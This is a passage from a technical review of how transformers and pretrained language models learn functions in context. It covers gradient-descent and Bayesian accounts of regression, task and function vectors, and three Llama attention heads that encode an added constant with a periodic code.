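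Networks built only from additions and multiplications do not have this limitation. In linear attention, for example, the gradient descent construction is exact. With ordinary training, however, the error of these networks still stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵, mainly because training on small random batches made the weight updates noisy. Liu and colleagues reduced this noise and trained the networks to reproduce individual gradient steps. When they applied a trained network repeatedly, the error fell to about 10⁻¹³, and it handled larger outputs far better. Because the networks were trained on gradient steps, they did not discover gradient descent from regression problems alone.

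### Two replies and the results they cover

A network may carry out an algorithm approximately, and only over the range of numbers in its training data. For example, the pairs of softmax heads that von Oswald and colleagues and He and colleagues found rely on eˢ − e⁻ˢ being close to 2s, where s is the score. When s is 0.1, the difference is 0.2003 instead of 0.2, but when s is 3, it is about 20 instead of 6. A network with these heads could follow gradient descent closely on inputs of the usual size and fail on larger ones.

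This reply explains the failures on larger inputs and outputs, the limits on precision, and Hill and colleagues' first experiment, in which the network never learned to embed some directions. It does not explain their second experiment, where the inputs and outputs each had the same distribution as in training.

The reply also weakens the original claim, because several methods give similar predictions on prompts like the training data. Identifying a mechanism requires predicting where the approximation fails and what kind of errors follow.

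Another reply is that a Bayes-optimal learner should use what it learned about the weights in training. If the training weights always lie in one subspace, the best learner searches only that subspace. It then needs fewer examples, but it fails when the weights lie outside it. This accounts for the second experiment by Hill and colleagues. It also fits their finding that a model trained on noisy outputs behaved like ridge regression on noise-free prompts, where ordinary least squares would have been better.

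But the Bayesian reply does not explain the failures on larger outputs. A Gaussian prior gives weight vectors of any length some probability, and without noise the Bayes-optimal answer approaches least squares at any scale. The models that Naim and colleagues trained on Gaussian weights should therefore have handled larger a and b. The reply also does not apply to inputs in new directions, because the prior on the weights does not depend on the training inputs.

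Together, the two replies explain most of the failures, at least in outline. They would narrow the claim that transformers run least squares to the claim that transformers approximate a form of regression adapted to the training tasks, over a limited range of numbers. Hill and colleagues conclude that no standard regression rule can explain their results. That is too strong for the experiment on weights, since least squares restricted to the training subspace is a regression rule and would fail in a similar way.

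### Recalling known functions or fitting new ones

The prior changes completely if training uses a fixed list of weight vectors instead of drawing a new one for every prompt. With k vectors on the list, the Bayes-optimal learner works out which of them the examples came from:

w = Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²)

Here Eⱼ is the summed squared error of the listed vector wⱼ on the examples, and σ² is the noise variance. The answer is a weighted average of the listed vectors, with most of the weight on those with small errors.

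Suppose the list contains only the slopes 2 and 5, the noise variance is 0.1, and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow y = 3x. The slope 2 has a summed squared error of 5 and the slope 5 has 20, so the recall method puts nearly all of the weight on 2. For the query 3, it predicts 6 instead of 9. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives a slope of 15/5.1, or about 2.94, and predicts 8.8. More examples from the same line would bring ridge regression closer to 9, but the recall method would still predict 6.

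Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that the number of vectors on the training list determines which method a transformer resembles. Below a threshold, its predictions are close to those of the recall method, and above it they approach those of ridge regression, which also works for functions not on the list. The recall method still has the lowest possible error on the training distribution, so a network above the threshold is not Bayes-optimal for its training data. This limits the Bayesian reply, because a trained network can generalize more broadly than its training prior justifies.

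Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a threshold of this kind for a single, slightly simplified linear attention layer. They compared its error on new weight vectors with its error on the listed ones. When the number of dimensions d, the examples per dimension and the training data are all very large, and there is no noise, the gap between the two errors is

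1 − k/d if k < d, and 0 if k > d

on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1. Noise multiplies the gap by a constant but leaves the threshold at k = d. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with it. The researchers also found a transition near k = d in a small network with softmax attention and MLPs, for inputs of 20, 40 and 80 dimensions.

A list of k vectors spans at most k dimensions, and on average a fraction 1 − k/d of a new vector's squared length lies outside them. The gap has exactly this size, which suggests that the layer fits the part of w inside the span and misses the rest. A linear layer cannot compute the exponentials in the recall formula, although Lu and colleagues describe the low-diversity regime as memorisation. The layer is more like the models that Hill and colleagues trained on weights from a subspace than a network that picks functions from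 a list. A full transformer may be able to fit within the span or pick from a list, so its threshold may have a different cause.

A longer list could not make recall a general method either. Lu and colleagues point out that the number of listed vectors recall needs to work well on new functions grows exponentially with the dimension. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of 10,000 training vectors would leave a large error.

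### Learning beyond the training tasks

The variety of the training functions depends on how different they are, as well as how many there are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how different they were in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. They used ten-dimensional weight vectors of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. Each model trained only on vectors within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, a region called a cap. An angle of 180° covers the whole sphere.

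With caps smaller than about 120°, the models worked well inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they worked almost equally well everywhere, including on vectors pointing almost directly away from the cap's centre. The threshold rose to about 135° with noisy outputs, but it hardly changed with the number of layers or dimensions. It therefore does not correspond to a fixed share of the sphere, since a 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface in ten dimensions but only 75% in three.

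A Bayes-optimal learner could not do this, because it assigns zero probability to vectors outside the cap. With enough examples, it would settle on the nearest vector inside. For a 120° cap and a vector at the opposite pole, that vector is 60° away, which gives a squared error of 1, no better than always answering 0. The trained models beat this learner on distant vectors even with caps of 45°, though at that size they are not yet fully accurate. Like the results of Raventós and colleagues, this shows that transformers do not simply adopt the training distribution as their prior.

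However, specialising made models trained on small caps more accurate than least squares inside those caps when they had few examples. Above the threshold, the models performed similarly to least squares, except that their error did not fall to exactly zero after ten examples.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 weight vectors drawn from caps of different sizes. With too few vectors, the models failed on new functions even inside the cap. With many vectors, models trained on a small cap worked on new functions only inside it, while those trained on a large cap also worked outside it. Neither the number of functions nor their spread can fully replace the other.

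These results appear to conflict with those of Hill and colleagues, whose models failed on weights in new directions. Goddard and colleagues suggest those models failed because their test weights were at right angles to their training weights. The training sets also differ in that vectors in even a small cap vary along every direction, while those in the subspace have no component along half of the directions. A network can extrapolate from partial variation along a direction, but not if there is no variation.

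Models trained on caps of at least 45° also worked on weight vectors shorter than 1. Shorter vectors produce smaller outputs, so this is consistent with the failures that Naim et al. and Liu et al. found with larger outputs.

### The choice can change during training

A model's method may also depend on when training stops. If the training functions come from a list of intermediate length, a transformer can first approach ridge regression and later shift towards recalling the listed functions. Researchers call this transient generalisation. The same test could therefore give different results at different points in training.

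Comparing predictions may not be enough to follow this change, because different beliefs about w can lead to the same average prediction. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, estimated the whole distribution over w implied by a model. They let the model generate a long series of outputs, fit a regression to the completed sequence, and repeated this many times. The spread of the fitted weight vectors approximates the distribution. Starting from an empty prompt gives the model's implied prior, and starting from some examples gives its updated distribution. The threshold and the transient phase both appeared in these distributions, for linear regression and two other tasks.

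Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a possible explanation, although they did not study regression. They trained two-layer models to predict Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They found two thresholds in the number of training chains. Above the lower one, the circuit for new chains forms before the circuit for recalling known ones. Between the two thresholds, the network handles new chains for a while, then loses this ability as it switches to recall. Above the upper one, it never switches, apparently because it cannot store the training chains reliably. The same competition between circuits could produce the transient phase in regression, but these circuits count and match discrete states, so they would have to change to handle real-valued inputs.

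## Number functions in pretrained language models, and the vector that carries the rule

A pretrained language model has learned to predict text and processes numbers as tokens, so it may infer a function quite differently from a transformer trained on regression, if it can infer one at all.

### How accurate language models are on number functions

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave input-output pairs to leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. On linear and nonlinear problems, the models rivalled standard methods such as linear regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. As the number of examples grew, the best models' predictions became nearly as good as those of the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight.

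Akata and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models on random curves and surfaces. The models' errors fell faster on smoother functions as the number of examples rose towards 49. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well, and both did better than the 8-billion-parameter model. The number of input dimensions, from one to four, made no noticeable difference.

Other model families did worse. The largest Llama model (70 billion parameters) only occasionally had a lower error than would be expected from copying the nearest example's output, and the smaller ones never did. The smallest (3 billion) had errors well above 1, far outside the range of the outputs. Gemma models did better than Llama. Both Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger one did worse.

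The benchmarks also make the Qwen-3 results look stronger than they are. Akata and colleagues gave the functions and the noise the same variance, 0.001. Always answering 0, the average output, would give a mean absolute error of about 0.036, while knowing the function exactly would still leave an error of 0.025 because of the noise. Copying the nearest example gives an error of at least about 0.036, even when that example is right next to the query, because the copied output has its own noise. A model could therefore beat the nearest-example benchmark just by learning the typical output.

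The small gap may also explain why extra dimensions did no harm. In four dimensions, the nearest of 49 examples typically lies about 7 units from the query. Under the formula that Akata and colleagues give for their smooth functions, the function's values at two points that far apart have a correlation of only about 0.05, so even the best method could do little more than predict the average. The faster improvement on smoother functions is better evidence that the models use the inputs, although averaging the outputs in the prompt would also work better on smoother functions.

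Akata and colleagues then trained the models further on smooth functions, which brought their errors closer to those of the statistical benchmark. So the original models could have learned more from the examples than they did.

### Comparisons with gradient descent

Errors like these do not show which method the model uses. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) designed a direct comparison for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Their design gives the model random linear functions and compares its mean squared error with that of GD++ and of one gradient descent step from zero. It also includes sine waves to test the model on nonlinear functions. However, the paper reports no TinyLlama results. Its results for pretrained models come from GPT-4o-mini and a small Gemini model on a classification task,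 and it does not compare them with gradient descent.

Even a close match in mean squared error would be weak evidence, because two methods can make equally large errors on different prompts. Changing the order of the examples would be a more informative test. A gradient step on the summed error gives the same answer in any order, so a model whose answer depends on the order is either weighting the examples unequally or doing something else.

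The sparsity comparison by Shen and colleagues is evidence against one arrangement of weights for gradient descent, but not against gradient descent in general. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) cites work by Dai and colleagues, focused on classification, that reports evidence for a connection between in-context learning and gradient descent in language models. None of these comparisons establishes whether a pretrained language model fits a line by gradient descent.

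### Compressing the examples into a vector

Hendel and colleagues tested a different account, in which the model works in two stages. It first compresses the examples S into a vector θ that does not depend on the query, and then applies the rule in θ to the query x:

answer = f(x; θ(S))

In the opening example, θ would have to specify "multiply by 3, then add 2", and the rest of the network would apply that rule to 4. The linear attention layer that performs a gradient step works differently, since it never stores the slope.

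A normal run can't show whether a model works in two stages, because every layer can read both the examples and the query. Hendel and colleagues separated the stages as follows:

1. They gave the model examples of a task, such as fruits and their colours, followed by an irrelevant "dummy" query and an arrow.
2. They recorded the residual stream at the arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
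3. They ran the model on a new prompt with only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the residual stream at the arrow after layer L with the task vector.

The real query cannot have influenced the vector, and the later layers cannot access the examples, so they must get the rule from the vector and the query from its own position in the prompt.

The tests covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, grammar, factual knowledge and simple operations on letters and lists. The models came from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families and had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the best L for each model, always an intermediate layer, the method kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with the full prompt. Without examples or a task vector, they reached only 10–20%.

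Another experiment left the examples in place but inserted the vector for a conflicting task. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples mapped each letter to the next one and the vector was for capitalizing it, the model followed the vector 77% of the time. The later layers thus rely mainly on the vector even when they have access to the examples.

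*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a similar comparison to define when a task vector has formed. Accuracy with the vector inserted must be close to accuracy with the full prompt and higher than accuracy with the query alone. The evidence for word tasks is good by this standard, but Hendel and colleagues did not test arithmetic, and they note that more complex tasks may need more than one vector. They also do not explain how the network builds or uses the vector.

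### Choosing the heads by their average indirect effect

The residual stream at the arrow contains much besides the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the last position. They measured each head's effect in four steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, and average the head's output at the last position.
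2. Run the model on a prompt whose example outputs are shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the rule.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, replacing only this head's output with the average from step 1.
4. Subtract the probability of the correct answer in step 2 from its probability in step 3.

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's indirect effect on that prompt is 0.06. Averaging over shuffled prompts and tasks gives the average indirect effect.

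Todd and colleagues selected the 10 attention heads with the largest average indirect effects in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads. Most of the selected heads were in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the outputs of the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream at a layer about a third of the way through the network, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the residual stream.

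The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation into French. The average covers only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
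| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Choosing the heads matters most when the prompt has no examples. Adding GPT-J's average residual stream at the same position, without selecting heads, gave only 9.5% accuracy. The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to openings such as "When I think of the word…", GPT-J produced the antonym 46–68% of the time, up from less than 3% without it.

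The gap between 57.5% and 90.8% for GPT-J suggests that a prompt supplies some information that the vector does not. Even shuffled examples show the format of the task and the kind of output required.

For number functions, "3x + 2" and "5x + 1" count as different tasks and need separate vectors, because averaging over both sets of prompts in step 1 would mix their rules together. The ranking also averages over tasks, so a head that matters only for arithmetic could score low. The test replaces one head at a time, so it can miss heads that have an effect only together.

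### Why the vector need not be an offset to the answer

Adding the same vector for every query directly raises or lowers each token's output score by a fixed amount, apart from normalisation. This direct effect alone could favour the names of capitals in general, for example, but could not favour Paris for France and Rome for Italy.

Atkinson and Harsha (2024), in *In-context Learning*, give antonyms as another case where a fixed offset fails. The same offset would have to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", so adding it twice would have to give back the original word, which only an offset of zero does.

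The slope is the difficult part of a number function. If a network represented numbers along a line, "add 2" could be a fixed offset, but "multiply by 3" would need an offset that depends on the query, because it adds 8 to a query of 4 and 10 to a query of 5.

The vector can still produce such changes through the later layers, because these are nonlinear. Suppose the residual stream at the last position holds the query x, between 0 and 100, and an entry s that is normally 0. A later MLP could compute

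answer = x + 2·max(0, x + 100s − 100) + 2s

With s = 0, the maximum is 0 and the answer is x. Adding a vector that sets s to 1 changes the answer to x + 2x + 2 = 3x + 2, so a query of 4 gives 14 and a query of 5 gives 17. The same vector works for both queries because it switches on a calculation that depends on the query. A vector can also change the query vectors of later attention heads, so that those heads read from different positions. The arithmetic example is artificial, and real networks may select rules in other ways.

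Todd and colleagues' results support the idea that their vectors start a computation. The vectors worked well in early and middle layers, but their effect dropped sharply in late layers. If a vector acted only as an offset, it would work equally well in late layers, because the residual stream would carry it to the end from any layer.

They also tested whether the vectors merely promote likely output words. For each vector, they built another that gave the original's top 100 tokens the same scores. The new vector reached 4.8% accuracy on antonyms, against 48.2% for the original, and 58.1% on capitals, against 83.2%. Promoting likely answers could therefore account for much of the effect on some tasks but not others.

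Some function vectors can be added together to combine their functions. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in a list", added the one for "copy the last item", and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". GPT-J then gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same method reached only 7% for antonyms. Adding vectors would not be enough for affine functions in general, because the sum of the vectors for "multiply by 3" and "add 2" does not specify which operation comes first, and 3x + 2 differs from 3(x + 2).

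### How single examples add up

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a related idea for function vectors, mainly in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They did not average over prompts, but computed a separate function vector v for each one. They then let the last position read only example i and the query, which gave a vector vᵢ for each example. Finally, they used least squares to fit

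v ≈ Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

where each weight wᵢ belongs to a position in the prompt and is the same for all prompts in a batch.

The fitted sums pointed in nearly the same direction as the full vectors, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Wang and colleagues recovered most of the full vectors' effect on accuracy by adding the sums to prompts without examples.

An attention head's output is a weighted sum by definition, but Wang and colleagues argue that this does not guarantee a good fit with fixed weights, because the attention weights usually change from prompt to prompt. The fixed-weight sum also fitted better than control versions with mismatched example vectors.

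Examples do not contribute equally. On ordinary tasks, the heads gave more attention to later examples, whereas a plain gradient step would not depend on their order. On tasks with ambiguous examples, attention also depended on content. The example "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "make → made" fits only the past-tense rule. In prompts with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention when the examples could not attend to one another, and 61% when they could.

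Reading earlier examples could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend, or by changing the content they collect. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues ran all four combinations of query and key vectors from the intact model or from a version with isolated examples, and of values from either one. Let F(a, b) be the accuracy with the resulting function vector, where a is 1 if the query and key vectors come from the intact model and b is 1 if the values do. The credit for attention is then

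½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

and the credit for content follows by swapping the roles of a and b. If F(0,0), F(1,0), F(0,1) and F(1,1) were 50%, 70%, 55% and 80%, attention would receive 22.5 of the 30 percentage points gained and content 7.5. In the actual experiments on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, attention usually received more credit, while changes in content sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

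As Wang and colleagues point out, this differs from the regression theory. In the gradient descent construction, an example's weight is xᵢ·x_q, which depends on how its input relates to the query. The heads in their language models instead attend more to examples that make the task clear. Replacing the examples changed which ones got more attention on most of the ambiguous tasks, while replacing the query mainly changed the total attention to examples.

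It is uncertain how far the additive account applies to affine functions. Wang and colleagues tested only words and characters, where one good example can identify the rule. A single pair of numbers cannot identify an affine function, since 1→5 fits "add 4", "multiply by 5" and "multiply by 3, then add 2". One gradient step from zero has the additive form, because it sums yᵢ(xᵢ, 1) over the examples, but an exact fit depends on differences between examples. If the second pair is 2→8, for instance, the slope is (8 − 5)/(2 − 1) = 3. A language model could still fit the pattern if it computes this difference at the second example's position, by attending to the first, and stores it there before the heads collect it.

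### Function vectors for arithmetic

Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, applied function vectors to sums such as "6 + 6 + 3 =". A single solved example raised the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from 28.3% to 52.1%, and further examples did not help. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with numbers up to 999, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 76.7%. They report that adding a function vector to prompts without an example raised accuracy to the level reached with one example.

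This shows that such vectors can help with numbers, but not that they can carry a slope or an intercept. The operations are already in the query, so the model does not need to infer them from the example. The example may mainly show that a number should come next and in what format.

Tests with altered examples fit this reading only in part. Polyakov and colleagues selected problems that Pythia solved only when it had an example, and then changed the example's result. Pythia still solved 37.4% of the problems when the result was a wrong number, and 30.6% when it was in a different format, such as "eight" instead of "8". They conclude that a consistent format matters more than a correct result, but the difference is small, and Pythia failed on most of the problems after either change.

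### Success varies widely between models

Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues each tested only a few model families. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 word tasks and compared the accuracy without examples, but with a vector, to the accuracy with five examples. The table gives the share of model–task combinations that reached at least 50%, 90% or 100% of the five-example accuracy:

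| Method | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

To find the best settings, Da Silva and colleagues searched over layers, numbers of heads and multipliers for the strength of the vector, which allows up to 2,048 combinations for a model with 32 layers. They kept the highest score on a test set of 50 word pairs, so the results in the middle row are optimistic.

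The best layer and the number of heads needed differed between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. When Mistral had to name capitals, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, more than a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small set of heads carries the task. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters that Da Silva and colleagues tested. They found no architectural feature that explained the differences.

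A model may still represent the task internally when an intervention fails, because these methods change one position at one layer and the information could be spread over several layers or positions. The results still hold for models where the vectors work, since those interventions did change the answers. But because models vary, researchers who find the heads behind a numeric rule in one model, such as those that carry an added constant, cannot assume that other models use a similar set.

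## The three attention heads that learn to add a constant

The word tasks don't show whether a function vector can carry a number that the model must work out from the examples. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied this with one of the simplest affine rules, y = x + k, in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*. Most of their experiments used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. Every prompt gave five examples with the same k and then a query. With k = 17, the examples might include 3→20 and 41→58, and the query might be 25. The inputs ranged from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. The model's accuracy was 0.87.

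In many word tasks, a model can infer part of the answer from the query alone. For example, a model that sees "iPhone 5" can guess that the task is to name the company. When the task is to add a constant k, a query such as 25 contains no information about k, so the model has to get k from the examples.

Most of the errors on the prompts with examples probably come from working out k or from the unusual format, rather than from the addition itself. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports 97.29% accuracy for the same model on written-out sums of numbers with one to six digits.

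### Choosing the heads together

Todd and colleagues ranked heads by their average indirect effect, which tests one head at a time. Hu and colleagues searched for a good combination instead. For every head h and every k, they averaged the head's output at the last position over 100 prompts, using each query from 1 to 100 once. This gives a vector hₖ. They then formed the weighted sum

vₖ = Σₕ cₕ hₖ

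over all 1,024 heads, with each coefficient cₕ between 0 and 1. They added vₖ to the residual stream of a prompt that contained only a query, about a third of the way through the network. The search adjusted the coefficients to minimise

average of −log p(x + k) + 0.05 Σₕ cₕ

where p(x + k) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The second term pushes coefficients towards zero unless they improve the answers.

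The search used 25 of the 30 constants. It gave 33 heads a coefficient above 0.2, in most cases exactly 1, and the other 991 heads a coefficient below 0.01. The weighted sum reached an accuracy of 0.83 on new queries with the 25 constants and 0.87 on the five constants left out of the search. With five examples in the prompt, the model scored 0.89 and 0.92 on the same two groups. The choice of heads therefore does not depend on particular values of k.

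Adding up the 33 heads chosen by the search with equal weights gave 0.85. The 33 heads with the largest average indirect effects gave 0.31, and the top 10, the number that Todd and colleagues used, gave 0.05. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the search optimised performance on the same task used to score both methods. But testing heads separately also has a real disadvantage here, because even the best head has little effect by itself at its normal strength.

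### From 33 heads to three

Some of the 33 heads might only tell the model to answer with a number. To find those that carry k, Hu and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging a head's vector hₖ over all 30 constants so that it no longer distinguishes k = 17 from k = 5. The table shows the accuracy when only some of the 33 heads keep their information about k:

| Heads that keep information about k | Accuracy |
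|---|---|
| All 33 | 0.85 |
| The 11 in layers 13 and 15 | 0.83 |
| Those in layer 15 | 0.71 |
| Those in layer 13 | 0.27 |
| The 22 outside layers 13 and 15 | 0.05 |
| Three heads in layers 13 and 15 | 0.79 |
| The best two of these three | 0.61 |
| The best one | 0.21 |

The three heads are heads 2 and 1 in layer 15 and head 6 in layer 13, with layers and heads numbered from 0. Hu and colleagues found them by scaling the output of one head at a time. Head 2 in layer 15 reached 0.85 at six times its normal strength, as much as all 33 heads together. The other two reached 0.83 and 0.66 at five times their normal strength. No other head in these layers exceeded 0.19 at any strength.

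These results suggest that the three heads carry roughly the same information, and that the model needs several mainly because each is weak. They also show that the three heads are sufficient only for conveying k. The other 30 heads still supplied their average outputs, which may help determine what kind of answer the model gives.

### What does the rest of the work

The three heads are important for learning k, but the model can still find k without them on many prompts. When Hu and colleagues mean-ablated the three heads to remove their information from prompts with five examples, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43. If the model could learn k only through these heads, it would have had to guess among 30 constants and would have been right about 3% of the time. They also ablated 20 random sets of three from the other 30 heads, and accuracy stayed at 0.86 or higher in 95% of these cases.

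The other 30 heads probably don't account for all of the remaining accuracy. In the experiments with added vectors, the eight others in layers 13 and 15 raised accuracy only from 0.79 to 0.83, and the 22 in other layers produced an accuracy of only 0.05 on their own. However, these experiments could miss some routes that are available with an ordinary prompt.

One such route is a head that brings in the answer x + k instead of k. Averaging its output over the queries 1 to 100 would cancel any part that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so the search could easily miss it. Later heads could also read k from the examples, which they cannot do when the prompt contains only a query. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) finds that heads in layers 23 and 26 of Llama-3 8B, well after the three heads, help the model infer an altered form of addition. Some heads may also contribute only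 when others fail, like the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

Ablating the three heads while holding every other head at its output from the intact run would distinguish backup heads from routes that are always active. If accuracy then fell well below 0.43, the other heads must have been compensating, whereas if it stayed at 0.43, they already carry k in normal operation. Hu and colleagues do not report this experiment or an ablation of all 33 heads in ordinary prompts.

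Heads can also suppress the correct answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied tasks in which three Pythia models had to label pairs of numbers by a hidden rule. Removing the heads that suppressed the correct label raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one model, removing the supporting heads and removing the suppressing heads had large, opposite effects on how strongly the model preferred the correct label, but removing both groups together had almost no effect. So when an ablation changes little, as with the random sets, the removed heads could still have made contributions that cancelled out. The search for the 33 heads could not give a suppressing head a negative coefficient, so it would have left such heads out.

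The smaller Llama models give a hint of something similar. Hu and colleagues repeated the selection on three other models, and in two of them the added vector worked better than the examples themselves:

| Model | Five examples | Heads from the search | Three heads | Heads by indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
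| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, a single head reached 0.95 when scaled to five times its normal strength. In the ordinary run, something may be interfering with the signal from these heads, or the signal may be too weak.

The account fits Qwen much less well. The search needed 210 heads to reach 0.34, so most of what Qwen does with five examples remains unexplained.

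### A periodic code for k

Each head's output comes from 128 numbers, but far fewer are enough to represent k. For each of the three heads, Hu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the 30 average vectors, one for each k, differ most. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variance. Keeping only these directions lowered accuracy with the three heads from 0.79 to 0.76.

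The vectors' coordinates along most of these directions rise and fall repeatedly as k increases, so Hu and colleagues looked for sine waves that they could reproduce with linear combinations of the six coordinates. They found six, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50.

A wave with period 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it depends only on the last digit. The same is true of waves with periods 2 and 5, because both divide 10. The four waves with these periods form the units part of the code. The waves with periods 25 and 50 form the magnitude part, which indicates roughly how large k is.

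To see how this works for k = 17, take a cosine for each period and add a sine as the second wave with period 10. (The fitted waves have different starting points, but the principle is the same.) The wave with period 10 turns through 36° for every unit of k, so 17 gives 612°, which is the same angle as 252°. Its cosine is −0.31 and its sine is −0.95. The other waves follow in the same way:

| k | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10, cosine | Period 10, sine | Period 25 | Period 50 |
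|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
| 17 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| 18 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.19 | −0.64 |
| 27 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | 0.88 | −0.97 |

The numbers 7, 17 and 27 have the same units part and differ in their magnitude part. The magnitude parts of 17 and 18 are close together, but their units parts are far apart. The network can therefore represent k precisely without needing any single coordinate to distinguish 30 levels.

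The evidence that the magnitude part is periodic is weak. As k goes from 1 to 30, a wave with period 50 completes only 60% of a cycle, and one with period 25 completes 1.2 cycles. Other smooth curves might fit equally well. Testing larger constants would show whether the pattern repeats.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has the same six periods in its three heads. In Qwen, only one of the three heads is clearly periodic. The other two behave differently for constants from 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen reads numbers digit by digit, while the Llama models treat every number below 100 as one token.

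### Testing the parts of the code

Finding periodic patterns in a model does not show that the model uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained language model it examined, and even in how often different numbers occur in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same data. But a linear probe predicted the last digit no better than chance from the LSTM's embeddings, while it did well on the transformer's.

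Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether each part of the code affects the answer. When they kept only the units part of a head's vector, the model usually got the last digit right, even though the full answer was often wrong. For k = 17, the units part alone would specify that the constant ends in 7, but not whether it is 7, 17 or 27. When they removed the units part, the model often got the last digit wrong, and almost all its wrong answers had this error. Corresponding tests supported the role of the magnitude part. The results were similar for both heads in layer 15 and somewhat weaker for the head in layer 13.

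Removing only the wave with period 2 hardly increased the errors. In the table, the two waves with period 10 already determine the last digit of k, which determines whether k is odd or even. This redundancy explains the result better than Hu and colleagues' suggestion that whether k is odd or even may be easy to get right, since even a random guess succeeds half the time. Guessing would still make many answers wrong.

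Experiments that change a model's activations along a few selected directions can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that such changes can alter the model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, even when the model does not normally use those directions for the task.

One safeguard is to compare the chosen directions with others. Tang, Jiang and colleagues made this comparison for factual relations in Llama-3-8B in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026). They corrupted the examples in a prompt and then restored the original activations along about 70 of the 4,096 directions in the residual stream. This recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Restoring all the other directions recovered none, and restoring random sets of the same size recovered little.

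The tests on k have a different safeguard, because the kind of error matches the part removed. An unrelated pathway would be unlikely to affect only the last digit. But the tests added vectors to prompts without examples, and did so at a layer before the ones where the three heads normally write. A stronger test would use ordinary prompts. For example, in a prompt with k = 17, one could replace the units part of the heads' outputs with the units part for 14. If the model uses the code as described, it should then add 14.

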